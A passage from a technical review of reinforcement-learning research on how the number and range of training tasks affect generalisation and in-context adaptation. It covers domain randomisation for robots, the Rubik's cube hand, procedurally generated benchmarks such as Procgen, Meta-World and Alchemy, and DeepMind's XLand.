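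The threshold rose only moderately as the problem grew, from about 16,000 tasks for lists of eight numbers to about 65,000 for lists of 32, although the space of possible lists grows exponentially. An agent therefore does not need training tasks that cover every possibility. The result also qualifies the argument that fully successful training leads to a Bayes-optimal agent. The weighted average is the Bayes-optimal predictor for the M training tasks, and the networks above the threshold made larger errors on those tasks than it did. They could handle new tasks because they fell short of that optimum. Raventós and colleagues suggest that the training process itself favours the more general method. In line with this, an explicit penalty on large weights lowered the threshold.

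### Two thresholds with different causes

A network that falls short of the optimum may be unable to memorise so many tasks, or it may find the general method before it has had time to memorise them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found that both happen, each with its own threshold.

Gibson and colleagues trained small transformers to predict sequences made of ten symbols. The current symbol determines the probabilities of the next one, and a table of these probabilities defines a task. A network can estimate the probabilities by counting how often each symbol has followed the current one, which works for any table. It can also work out which of its training tables produced the sequence and look up the probabilities stored in its weights. Looking up requires a shorter sequence than counting but fails on new tables. They traced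 separate circuits for counting and for looking up inside the trained networks. When they took the signal that identified one table and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another, the network made predictions for the wrong table.

With fewer than about 94 tables, the look-up circuit formed first and the counting circuit never developed. Memorising took longer with more tables, while the counting circuit took about the same time to form however many there were, so above that threshold the counting circuit formed first. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their starting weights learned different solutions, much like the bandit agents of Lange and Sprekeler.

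Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by interfering with the race. Slowing the growth of the counting circuit about doubled the threshold. Feeding the identity of the current table into one of the network's layers, which speeds up memorising, raised it about tenfold. This second intervention in effect makes a hidden difference visible. Visible differences can therefore make adaptation unnecessary on the training tasks and also greatly raise the number of tasks a network needs before it learns a method that works on new ones.

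Even when counting developed first, it did not always last. With between 94 and roughly 7,000 training tables, the networks generalised for a time and then lost the ability as training continued, because looking up gives smaller errors on those tables. The closer the number of tables was to 7,000, the longer the ability lasted. Gibson and colleagues argue that beyond that number the network can't reliably store and retrieve the tables, so it keeps counting. This upper threshold is an extrapolation, and a different method of estimating it gave about 5,000. The evidence that limited capacity causes the threshold is fairly good, though. In a simplified model, removing one layer from the part that turns a recognised table into predictions cut the threshold by a factor of ten.

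If this pattern holds more widely, larger networks will need more tasks before they generalise permanently, since they can memorise more. It also means a network may pass a test on new tasks halfway through training and fail it at the end.

### Range and length as well as number

The experiments so far used digits, lists and symbols. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, studied networks that predict what an environment will do after a given action, which is closer to what an agent needs. They distinguish environment recognition, in which the network identifies an environment from its training, from environment learning, in which it builds its predictions from the current experience. In simplified form, their limits on the error after T steps in a new environment are

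recognition error ≤ a(N − 1)/√T + d

learning error ≤ b√(|O||S||A|)/√T

where N is the number of training environments, d is the difference between the new environment and the most similar one in training, and |O|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions. The factors a and b do not depend on T. With enough experience, the learning error shrinks towards zero, while the recognition error never has to fall below d. But learning a complicated environment takes much more experience than recognising it.

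During training, the network is only run in training environments, so d is close to zero and recognition doesn't reduce accuracy. The formulas then suggest that training on a few complicated environments favours recognition, while training on many simple ones favours learning. The formulas only give upper limits on the errors, so this needs experimental support.

Wang, Chen and colleagues first used a cart that has to balance a pole, and created different environments by varying gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, and the pole's length. A network trained on four environments predicted those four well and new ones much worse. Training on 16 environments from a wide range of settings gave about the same results as training on 8,000 from a narrow range, and training on 8,000 from the wide range gave clearly better results than either. The number of tasks is a poor measure of diversity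 without a measure of how much they differ. Early in training, the network trained on four environments did better in new ones than it did when fully trained, much like the temporary generalisation in the networks of Gibson and colleagues.

The next experiment compared training on 128 random mazes with training on 32,000, using the same total number of images in both cases. The score below measures how accurately the network predicts the next image, and higher is better.

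| Training mazes | New maze, after 1 step | New maze, after 10,000 steps | Training maze, after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 26.0 |
| 32,000 | 16.4 | 24.7 | 25.1 |

The network with more varied training started out slightly worse in a new maze but ended up much better. It also lost more accuracy when the researchers shuffled some of the images in its context, as one would expect if it relied more on the context. But it needed long training sequences to benefit from the variety. When trained on sequences of 100 steps instead of 10,000, it scored only 20.3 after 10,000 steps in new mazes, less than the network trained on 128 mazes with long sequences.

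### From prediction to action

Much of this should carry over to agents, which can also either store solutions in their weights or work them out from context. The number and range of tasks, the network's capacity and the length of its experience should have similar effects on which of these an agent does. The thresholds should not carry over, because they ranged from 94 to more than 16,000 tasks even among these prediction problems.

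Acting also makes adaptation harder because an agent sees only what its own actions lead to. It may fail to learn a task because it never took the actions that would reveal it. A predictor doesn't have this problem, since it receives its evidence whatever it predicts, and the error limits above assume that the context covers all states and actions evenly. An agent also benefits from noticing a difference between environments only if that difference changes its best action, whereas a predictor benefits from noticing any difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues do not analyse rewards or policies.

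*Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on action, using a task generator called AnyMDP. Each task is a set of numbered states, with random rules for how actions lead from one state to another and where the rewards are. The states have no appearance that could reveal these rules, so the variation between tasks is hidden. AnyMDP also makes random actions very unlikely to reach valuable states, so an agent must explore systematically.

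One experiment isolated the effect of the number of tasks by using four training sets of 128,000 sequences each, drawn from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 different tasks with 16 states and 5 actions. Each set was used to train a separate network to predict the best action at every step. The experiment measured each network's gain from experience, meaning the percentage by which its error in predicting the best action falls as its context grows.

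| Training tasks | Best gain on new tasks | Steps to an 80% gain on training tasks | Steps to an 80% gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.9% | 880 | not reached |
| 1,000 | 38.0% | not reached | not reached |
| 10,000 | 84.4% | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | at least 84.8% | 5,200 | 5,100 |

(The researchers stopped training on the two smallest sets early, when performance on new tasks began to fall, which is why the network trained on 1,000 tasks did not reach 80 per cent even on those.)

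The network trained on 100 tasks recognised them quickly and learned little about new ones. The network trained on 128,000 tasks took about as long on a familiar task as on a new one, as one would expect if it learned each task afresh. This generality made it about six times slower on familiar tasks than the network that had memorised 100. Wang, Shao and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge such agents by how well they do after long experience, because a short test favours agents that only recognise tasks. The gain on new tasks was about the same with 10,000 training tasks as with 128,000, but with 10,000 or fewer, long training eventually reduced it, as in the prediction experiments.

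A larger version, trained on more AnyMDP tasks and then left to act for itself, did well on new tasks of the same kind. In tasks with 64 states, it got 91 per cent of the way from random behaviour to the best possible policy within 7,700 steps, while Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, took about 1.1 million steps to reach 84 per cent. It also coped with some problems designed by other people, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, although it scored lower than Q-learning when the ice was slippery. A network trained on tasks from an older generator, Garnet, did well on Garnet tasks but reached only 47 per cent on the AnyMDP tasks with 64 states. The tasks an agent can adapt to depend on the kind of tasks it was trained on, as well as how many.

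These networks learned by imitating a teacher, not from reward. The teacher knew each task's rules in advance, so it never had to explore. The results therefore show how task diversity affects an agent's use of experience, but they provide little evidence about whether diversity leads an agent trained on reward to seek out experience.

### Diversity while the weights are still changing

All these experiments tested networks after training had ended. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, studied how task diversity affects an agent whose weights keep changing as it moves from one set of tasks to the next. They built Banyan, a small grid world where the agent must make a goal object by carrying, combining and transforming other objects. They could vary the wall layout, the objects involved, and the structure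 of the recipe (its steps and their order).

In Banyan, the rules for what two objects turn into stay the same in every task, so the agent can learn them once and store them in its weights. It also sees the whole grid and the goal object, and its memory resets after each attempt. Combining the wrong objects may end the attempt at once, leaving the agent no chance to use what it has just found out. Banyan therefore mainly measures transfer, or how well knowledge stored in the weights from old tasks works in new ones, and hardly tests in-context adaptation.

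Seth and colleagues first trained agents on one set of tasks and then switched them to another. Success fell sharply at the switch when the first set had little diversity, but the drop shrank towards zero as the set included more layouts, objects or recipe structures. This held for two reinforcement-learning algorithms, one with 10 training runs per setting and the other with 3. Training on more recipe structures also helped agents to keep or improve their success on the first set while they practised on the second. Varying layouts or objects had no visible effect on this, perhaps because an agent can reuse the same order of steps for a new layout or new objects, while each new structure needs a different order.

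The benefit did not build up over a longer series. Seth and colleagues trained agents on ten sets in a row, with three runs for each level of diversity. With 16 layouts and 16 recipe structures per set, success at the end of training on each set rose from 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, which makes 65,536 combinations, it was 0.79 on the third set and only 0.81 on the tenth. However, these agents' success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 without further training on it, so they ended up better at tasks they had last practised nine sets earlier than at those they had just practised.

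Seth and colleagues interpret this as the agents continuing to learn what all the tasks have in common, at the expense of what is particular to each new set. They suggest that the features a network learns early may bias what it learns later, but they did not test this. Limited practice may be a simpler contributing factor. The agents trained for a fixed number of steps on each set, so those with 65,536 combinations practised each one far less. This would help explain a low score on the newest set, but not why the score on the first set was so much higher.

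The plateau persisted when Seth and colleagues used larger networks or a transformer, let agents revisit earlier tasks, replaced little-used parts of the network during training, or gave each set its own output layer. The separate output layers also removed the improvement on earlier tasks, which suggests that this improvement depends on using the same output layer for every set.

The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics simulator in which the agent controls motors and thrusters to make a green object touch a blue one but not a red one. Agents again trained on ten sets of tasks in a row, with three runs per setting and 100 million steps on each set. Success rates were lower overall. Agents kept improving across the sets at intermediate levels of diversity, and levelled off with 65,536 tasks per set. After all ten sets, agents with 1 or 256 tasks per set had forgotten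 much of the first set, while those with 65,536 had become slightly better at it.

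## Randomised simulators and procedurally generated benchmarks

Robotics gave researchers a practical reason to vary training tasks. Learning by trial and error can require millions of attempts, which would take too long on a real robot and might damage it, so researchers often train a policy in a simulator and then copy it to the robot. But every simulator gets some masses, frictions and delays wrong, and a policy that relies on these errors can fail on the hardware. Domain randomisation addresses this by randomly varying the simulator's appearance or physics during training. If the variation is wide enough, real-world conditions fall within the range the policy can handle.

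### From random colours to random physics

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, varied only appearance. They trained a network to locate objects on a table so that a robot arm could pick them up. For every training image, a program randomly changed the colours and patterns of all surfaces and the positions of the camera and lights, and added up to ten irrelevant objects. Although none of the images looked realistic, the network located simple shapes in real photographs to within about 1.5 centimetres on average, and a robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

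The network was robust only to features that had varied in its training images. Accuracy fell markedly when training used fewer than 1,000 random textures. When training images contained no irrelevant objects, adding such objects to the test photographs raised the average error to 7.2 centimetres, compared with 1.8 for the full method.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalises the principle. An image o(x, e) depends on relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and irrelevant properties e, such as its texture. Training minimises the average error over random draws of x and e. If the correct answer depends only on x, this favours predictions that ignore e. Random colours, like the painted walls in the previous section, therefore require no adaptation from the network. Tobin and colleagues' network also learned from correct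 answers rather than from reward.

Random physics is different because it can change the best action. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomised 95 parameters, including the masses of the arm's parts, the damping of its joints, the height of the table and the friction of the puck. Each part of the arm could have between a quarter of its normal mass and four times as much. The simulator drew most values at the start of each attempt and kept them fixed until it ended, about four seconds later, but it redrew the sensor noise and the exact delay between actions at every step. A policy can infer a fixed value and use it later in the attempt, but it can only learn to tolerate noise that changes at every step.

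Suppose the puck needs a push of strength 1 on a slippery table and 3 on a rough one, the tables look alike, and the penalty is the square of the error. If both tables are equally common, a policy without memory does best by always pushing with strength 2, which is off by 1 on either table. A policy with memory can also start with 2, observe how far the puck slides, and use the right strength from the second push on. The policy without memory can still see where the puck is and push again, so it may reach the target, but less efficiently.

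Peng and colleagues compared four policies on the real arm:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Attempts on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, random physics | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight steps as input, random physics | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, random physics | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, fixed physics | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomisation clearly helped. The benefit of memory is less certain, because with so few attempts the difference between 67 and 89 per cent could be chance. The policy with memory also succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts with a packet of crisps stuck under the puck, but a policy that was robust without adapting might do the same. Peng and colleagues did not test whether the policy improved during an attempt or whether erasing its memory made it worse. Their other comparisons suggest that much of the benefit of randomisation came from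 tolerance of noise. Success fell to 25 per cent when training left out sensor noise and to 29 per cent when it used a constant delay, but only to 64 per cent when it used constant masses for the arm.

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much precision a policy loses when it has to compromise between different conditions. They trained a simulated humanoid to reproduce recorded human movements, with or without random wind and gravity. Within the training range, the policy trained on varied conditions had an average position error of 132.7, compared with 117.2 for the policy trained without variation. Adding a network that inferred the current conditions from recent experience reduced the error to 121.5, recovering most of the lost precision. Outside that range, the policy trained without variation had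 the largest error, at 194.7, compared with 151.6 for the policy trained on varied conditions and 145.9 for the one that also inferred them.

### The robot hand

The most thorough evidence of adaptation from this period comes from OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), in which a five-fingered robot hand was trained to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Existing software worked out the moves, and the policy only had to carry them out by turning the cube over or rotating its top face. This was still difficult because the fingers can easily jam or drop the cube, and its internal friction is hard to simulate accurately.

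Earlier projects had set the range of each random parameter by hand. Akkaya and colleagues wrote an algorithm, automatic domain randomisation, that widened the ranges as the policy improved:

1. Training begins with a single setting, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. For each parameter, such as the size of the cube, the program keeps a lower and an upper limit.
3. In some runs, it sets one parameter exactly to one of its limits and draws the others from their current ranges.
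4. After enough of these runs, it compares the average number of successes with two thresholds. Above the higher threshold, it moves the limit outwards by a fixed step. Below the lower one, it moves the limit inwards.

This is a curriculum, a rule that picks training tasks based on what the agent can currently learn from. It also sped up training. Policies that Akkaya and colleagues trained on wide ranges from the start learned more slowly, and wider ranges slowed them further.

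The measure of how far the ranges have widened is

H = (1/d) · Σᵢ log(uᵢ − lᵢ)

where d is the number of parameters and uᵢ and lᵢ are the upper and lower limits of parameter i. Doubling the width of every range raises H by about 0.69. Akkaya and colleagues tested policies with different values of H on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions. An attempt ended after 50 successes in a row, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. They also trained a second network to judge from the policy's memory, after 4.8 seconds, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

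| Training ranges | H | Average successes on the real hand | Accuracy in reading block size from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −0.88 | 1.4 | 68% |
| Medium | −0.14 | 3.2 | 75% |
| Large | 0.13 | 13.3 | 79% |
| Extra large | 0.31 | 16.0 | 83% |

With wider ranges, the policy transferred better and its memory held more information about the block. However, policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, which could also explain the results in the table. A fairer comparison is between the policy with large ranges and one with hand-picked ranges that trained for as long. The policy with hand-picked ranges did slightly better in simulation but averaged only 2.7 successes on the real hand, compared with 13.3 for the policy with large ranges. This suggests that the ranges themselves matter, although Akkaya and colleagues made only ten attempts per policy.

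The best Rubik's cube policy was trained for several months, on the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience. It was tested on performing a full scramble, which is as hard as solving a scrambled cube. In ten attempts using a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces, the hand completed the full scramble twice and at least half of it six times. In ten attempts with cameras alone, it completed half the scramble twice and never finished it.

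Akkaya and colleagues tested for in-context adaptation in 10,000 simulated attempts. In each, the policy had to flip the cube 50 times with its weights frozen. The first flip took between five and six seconds on average and later ones about four, and failures were most common early on. They calculated these times only from attempts that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, the most difficult settings would have dropped out along the way, and the average time would have fallen even without learning.

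The cube's random and often awkward starting position also slowed the first turn, so faster later turns alone do not show that the policy adapted. Akkaya and colleagues therefore intervened after the tenth and thirtieth turns.

Wiping the policy's memory made the next turn of the cube take much longer, and the policy then sped up again. The hand, the cube and the physics were unchanged, so the slowdown shows that the memory had held useful information. The slowdown was smaller than the delay at the start because the cube was already in a good position.

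When they kept the policy's memory but resampled the physics, the policy also slowed down and then recovered. It failed more often than after the memory wipe, probably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics.

In the third test, Akkaya and colleagues disabled a randomly chosen joint. Failures jumped and then gradually became rarer, but performance never quite matched that of hands with a joint broken from the start, which themselves never did as well as intact hands. They suggest that the policy's memory may have settled too firmly on the intact hand, or that the policy had less time to learn about the broken one.

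The second network's accuracy gives some idea of what the policy remembered. At the start of an attempt, its predictions of the cube's size were little better than chance, but within five seconds they were right more than 80 per cent of the time. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50 to 60 per cent. Mass was easier to predict from the memory of the block policy, which tosses the block around, so weight matters more to its task. The memory apparently keeps information that is useful for the task, although training never rewarded the policy for recording physical properties.

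Together, these tests are strong evidence of a limited kind of in-context adaptation. The policy received each goal from outside and adapted only to physics. Ordinary handling reveals how heavy or slippery a cube is, so the policy never had to give up reward to gain information. Akkaya and colleagues themselves describe their policy as learning the dynamics of its environment, a process engineers call system identification.

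### Unfamiliar and damaged bodies

Later work on walking robots also varied the robot's body. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and randomised their joints, masses and motor settings. The policy is a transformer that receives no explicit description of the body it controls. Its memory holds up to 18 seconds of experience and, as in the training method of Duan and colleagues, carries over from one trial to the next.

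Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on simulations of ten existing robots that were not in the training set. On a scale where 1 means the robot reached its destination, LocoFormer averaged 0.96 at first and 0.98 after five seconds of practice. Policies trained specifically for each robot averaged 0.99. A transformer that received measurements of the robot's body, but whose memory covered only a little over a second, averaged 0.78. A recurrent network trained in the same way as LocoFormer averaged only 0.37, so training on varied bodies was not enough without a suitable network. Practice helped little on average, but it raised the score of a two-legged robot without ankles from 0.87 to 0.96.

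In tests on real robots, the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot as it walked. It tipped forwards, shifted its weight and was walking on the other three legs after two to three seconds, although its training had not included three-legged walking. A robot with its lower legs cut off stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began to make large swings from the hips and moved forward. Another robot had to balance on two legs without ankle motors. It fell on its first trial and walked stably on its third, using its memory of the earlier falls.

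Liu and colleagues reported no success rates for those demonstrations and did not wipe the memory to see whether the improvement depended on it. The demonstrations are therefore weaker evidence than the controlled tests of the robot hand, even though the changes were larger. The falls seem to have been accidents that the policy learned from, since no test checked whether it ever risked a fall to gain information.

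Other researchers have built more of the adaptation by hand. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) trained one network to walk given a description of the robot's body, and another to estimate the range of each joint and the mass of the trunk from the last 0.4 seconds of movement. A real 15.7-kilogram robot kept walking with one leg fully locked, and also with an extra load of 5 kilograms, while policies without adaptation failed. In simulation, the system did much better than a policy given the movement history without explicit estimates. It adapts faster than LocoFormer, but only to the two kinds of change that its designers chose to estimate.

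*PolyMorph* (2026) describes a policy with memory for robots of different shapes. The policy receives each robot's body plan as an input, so it does not need to discover the main differences between bodies. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026), a robot with damaged legs briefly tries promising ways of walking and then selects one. The robot experiments deliberately, but it follows a search rule written by its designers. Good recovery from damage can therefore come from learned memory, a purpose-built estimator or an explicit search, and an observer cannot tell which from the behaviour alone.

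### Separate levels for training and testing

In research on video games, the main concern was memorisation. Researchers commonly trained and tested an agent on the same levels, so they could not tell whether it had learned to play or had memorised those levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a platform game called CoinRun to distinguish the two. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed set and test it on new ones. The difference between its scores on the two is the generalisation gap.

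Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. Agents did much worse on new levels when the training set held fewer than about 4,000, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000. An unlimited supply of levels gave the best results. Larger networks narrowed the gap, as did standard methods against memorisation, such as randomly altering parts of the images. (High scores on new levels do not show that an agent is looking for the coin, since running to the right works equally well.)

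*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes mazes, shooting games and platform games. Agents memorised small training sets in almost every game, and in some they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to score as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the set passed a certain size, even though a larger set should be harder to memorise. One likely reason is that training on many levels favours skills that help in all of them.

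CoinRun and Procgen measure zero-shot performance, and the agent in the main experiments had no memory for recording what it learned. The screen usually shows what to do next, so a single fixed policy can do well on every level. The figure of 10,000 levels therefore indicates how many levels an agent needs to train on before its fixed policy works on new ones. Unlike the thresholds in the previous section, it doesn't indicate when an agent starts to learn from experience.

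*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that memory could still help on new levels. In its example, an agent has to name what is in a picture and can keep guessing until it is right, with a small penalty for each wrong guess. The agent knows the answers for its training pictures and can give them at once. On a new picture, a fixed policy may repeat the same wrong answer forever, while an agent with memory could rule out the answers it has already tried. Limited training thus leaves an agent uncertain about new tasks even if it can see everything on the screen. But the training levels do not reward it for handling that uncertainty, because it can learn the right answers to all of them.

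### Millions of tasks

Two newer benchmarks test different abilities. Both run entirely on graphics processors, which makes it practical for academic groups to train agents on millions of tasks.

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) designed *XLand-MiniGrid* for meta-reinforcement learning. The agent moves around a small grid and can pick up and put down objects, some of which change when they are next to each other. In one task, a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns into a red circle, which the agent then has to place beside a green circle. Putting the purple square next to a yellow circle instead makes the task impossible until the next trial. The agent sees neither the rules nor the goal. The objects start in new places on every trial, so the agent has to remember which combinations worked and cannot just repeat a successful route. The benchmark includes sets of a million or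 more tasks at several levels of difficulty. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues trained recurrent agents with the RL² method at millions of steps per second, and found that the harder sets remained challenging.

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) created *Kinetix*, the physics simulator in which Seth and colleagues checked their Banyan results, and used it to generate tens of millions of problems. Every problem has the same goal, to make the green object touch the blue one and not the red one, but the shapes, joints and motors vary so much that the problems include walking robots, grasping arms and simple video games. After training on random problems, an agent solved some problems designed by people on its first attempt. Training it a little further on a specific problem worked much better than training an agent from scratch, and solved some problems that ordinary training could not solve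 at all.

In Kinetix, the agent can see the whole scene and the goal never changes. Success on an unfamiliar problem is therefore evidence of general skill in physical control that the agent acquired during training. Further training changes the agent's weights. Only XLand-MiniGrid requires the agent to discover hidden rules within an episode.

Generalisation also depends on whether training varies the worlds, the goals or both. Grigsby and colleagues tested this in a grid of 81 squares, where they could change the arrangement of the squares and their rewards independently. Agents had six trials to find the best square and stay on it. Training on either more arrangements or more rewards improved performance on new tasks, but closing the performance gap between training and test tasks required many of both. They point out that new environments are becoming easy to generate, while designing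 rewards for everything an agent might have to do remains difficult. An agent trained on a benchmark with millions of worlds and one goal may therefore be unable to adapt to a new goal.

### New kinds of task

Agents generalise most easily to new examples of the kinds of task they trained on. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) created *Meta-World* to test whether agents can also handle new kinds of task. It consists of 50 kinds of task for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object to a target, each with many starting positions. In the ML1 test, an agent trains on one kind of task and has to find hidden goal positions. It trains on ten kinds in ML10 and 45 in ML45, and in both tests it then faces five others.

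The meta-reinforcement-learning methods that Yu, Quillen and colleagues tried could handle variations of a single task fairly well but had trouble learning even ten kinds of task at once. On new kinds of task, no method succeeded in more than about 40 per cent of attempts. Ten or even 45 kinds may be too few, given that the prediction networks in the previous section needed thousands of tasks before they generalised.

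Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, report success rates above 50 per cent on new kinds of task in both ML10 and ML45, well ahead of the other methods they compared. METTA's memory during a trial is a small network whose weights change at every step according to a learned rule. At the end of each trial, the agent stores a summary that it can consult in later ones. The rest of the network stays fixed. Because the memory used during a trial consists of weights, METTA's adaptation through memory is hard to separate from adaptation through weights.

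However, the higher scores on new kinds of task may owe more to skills that carry over from training than to fast learning during the test. In ML10 and ML45, the agent can see the goal position and mainly has to work out which kind of task it faces. When Najar and colleagues switched off the step-by-step memory updates but let the agent keep using its summaries of earlier trials, performance on ML10 was about the same.

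Memory updates mattered much more when the agent lacked essential information. In the ML1 pushing task, which hides the goal, the full agent did far better on its first trial than the version without updates, which had still not caught up after 25 trials. Switching off the updates also greatly reduced success in a maze that gave a reward only at a hidden goal. The full agent explored about 45 per cent of the accessible maze, compared with 25 and 33 per cent for two transformer-based agents, one of which covered exactly the same area on every trial. METTA's trials overlapped less, which suggests that it used its memory to search new places. Because the only reward was at the goal, the agent did not have to give up a safe reward to explore.

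### Hidden rules that agents failed to learn

In Meta-World, an agent may fail because the new task needs a movement it has never learned. Wang, King and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind designed the benchmark *Alchemy* to test more directly whether agents learn hidden structure. The agent dips stones into potions to make them more valuable and then puts them into a cauldron to collect their value. Each episode has new rules for what the potions do, and these rules stay the same for ten trials. The rules follow regular patterns, so an agent that has tried a few potions can work out what some of the others will do.

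Two strong reinforcement-learning agents failed to make use of this. The better one, which had a transformer memory, earned about 156 points per episode, compared with about 146 for a simple rule that applies potions at random until a stone is valuable enough, and about 284 for a Bayes-optimal player. Replacing the 3D world with a simple list of symbols barely changed the agent's score, so difficulty seeing or moving objects was not the problem. When Wang, King and colleagues supplied the hidden rules as an extra input to the symbolic version, scores rose sharply, which showed that the agent could use the rules but had not learned to discover them.

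This is a serious counterexample to the idea that hidden variation and memory are enough to produce adaptation. The rules recur across trials, the agent can remember what happened, and knowing the rules nearly doubles the reward, yet the agent still learned something close to a fixed strategy. The cause may be the same as in the bandit with a safe arm, since random dipping already brings a fair reward, but the experiments do not establish this.

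Ke, Sawyer and colleagues (2024) later gave language models a text version of Alchemy in *Can Foundation Models Actively Gather Information in Interactive Environments to Test Hypotheses?* The models did not improve over the trials until the researchers prompted them to summarise their observations so far. The task is thus learnable in context, but these models had far broader training and relied on the researchers' instruction to summarise.

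### Adaptation or further training

*On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Mandi, Abbeel and James, 2022) compares meta-reinforcement learning with a simpler approach, in which one agent is trained on many tasks in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned, meaning that its weights are trained further on the new task. The experiments used Procgen, Atari games and a set of robot-arm tasks, and tested agents on entirely new games or tasks instead of new levels of familiar ones. The simpler approach did as well as meta-reinforcement learning or better, and usually required less computation.

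Varied training can therefore make an agent quicker to learn new tasks without producing a learning procedure in its memory. The training may only provide useful skills and ways of processing images, which further training then adjusts. Kinetix later showed the same effect on a larger scale by fine-tuning an agent trained on millions of tasks. But fine-tuning requires someone to run a training algorithm on the new task, often for many steps, so it does not let a robot recover from a locked knee within three seconds.

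Najar and colleagues compare METTA with seven other meta-reinforcement-learning methods, but not with an agent trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned. Without that comparison, their Meta-World results cannot show that training for fast adaptation caused any high score on a new kind of task.

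## XLand and DeepMind's adaptive agent

In the same year as Alchemy, which varied the hidden rules of a single game, DeepMind also built XLand, a simulator that varied the game itself. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained in XLand on millions of tasks. In 2023, DeepMind added hidden rules to XLand and trained its adaptive agent, AdA, to discover them by trial and error.

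### Worlds, games and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is a 3D landscape of platforms and ramps, with objects such as purple cubes and yellow spheres that players can carry. The game gives each player a goal. The co-players are other agents, who may help, compete or get in the way. The same goal can require different behaviour depending on the world and the co-players. Holding a yellow sphere is trivial if the sphere is in front of the player, but the player has to search for it if it is out of sight, and compete for it if a co-player wants it too.

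A program builds the goals from simple relations, such as being near, on top of, holding or seeing something, and their opposites. A relation φ has the value 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not. A goal consists of one or more options, each of which requires one or more relations to hold at the same time. The reward at each step is

r = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ

where φᵢⱼ is relation j of option i. The minimum is 1 only if every relation in an option holds, and the maximum is 1 if at least one option is complete. A player whose goal is "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or see the opponent" earns 1 at every step in which either option is complete, up to 900 in a two-minute game. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's goal is not to be seen.

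Stooke and colleagues calculate that 200 relations, combined into goals with three options of three relations each, allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games. Training covered a tiny part of this space. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final round of training played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, completing 200 billion steps across 3.4 million different tasks.

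Little of this variety was hidden from the agents. They saw their own goals, and the physics never changed, so they only had to discover their co-players' goals and the parts of the world that were out of sight. They did not receive their reward as an input, so they also had to judge from the images whether they had reached the goal.

### Filtering the training tasks

Most randomly drawn tasks are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn from. Stooke and colleagues therefore ran the agent ten times on each proposed task, ran a policy of random actions ten times for comparison, and kept the task only if it passed three tests. Their example thresholds show how this works:

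- The agent scores no more than 450 points on any attempt, so it has not yet mastered the task.
- The agent beats the random policy by more than 2 points on every attempt, so its actions already make a difference.
- The random policy averages less than 5 points, so luck is not enough.

Because the best thresholds change as agents improve, Stooke and colleagues trained several agents side by side with different thresholds and periodically replaced a weaker agent with a slightly altered copy of a better one. They did this for five generations, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

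In an experiment modelled on the third generation, removing the filter caused a drop of about 65 per cent in the score that agents reached on at least 90 per cent of tasks.

### What the XLand agents could and could not do

The test set contained 11,746 held-out tasks. The final agent earned some reward in 95 per cent of them, and Stooke and colleagues found that the rest were impossible even for a person, mostly because they required an opponent to cooperate against its own interest. A single rewarded step out of 900 counted as success, so the 95 per cent measures the range of tasks the agent could handle more than how well it did them. On 42 hand-designed tasks, the agent averaged 585 points out of at most 900. The tasks included hide and seek, where the agent often ran up a ramp to the side of a platform facing away from the seeker, and capture the flag, where it usually carried the opponent's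 cube back to its own base.

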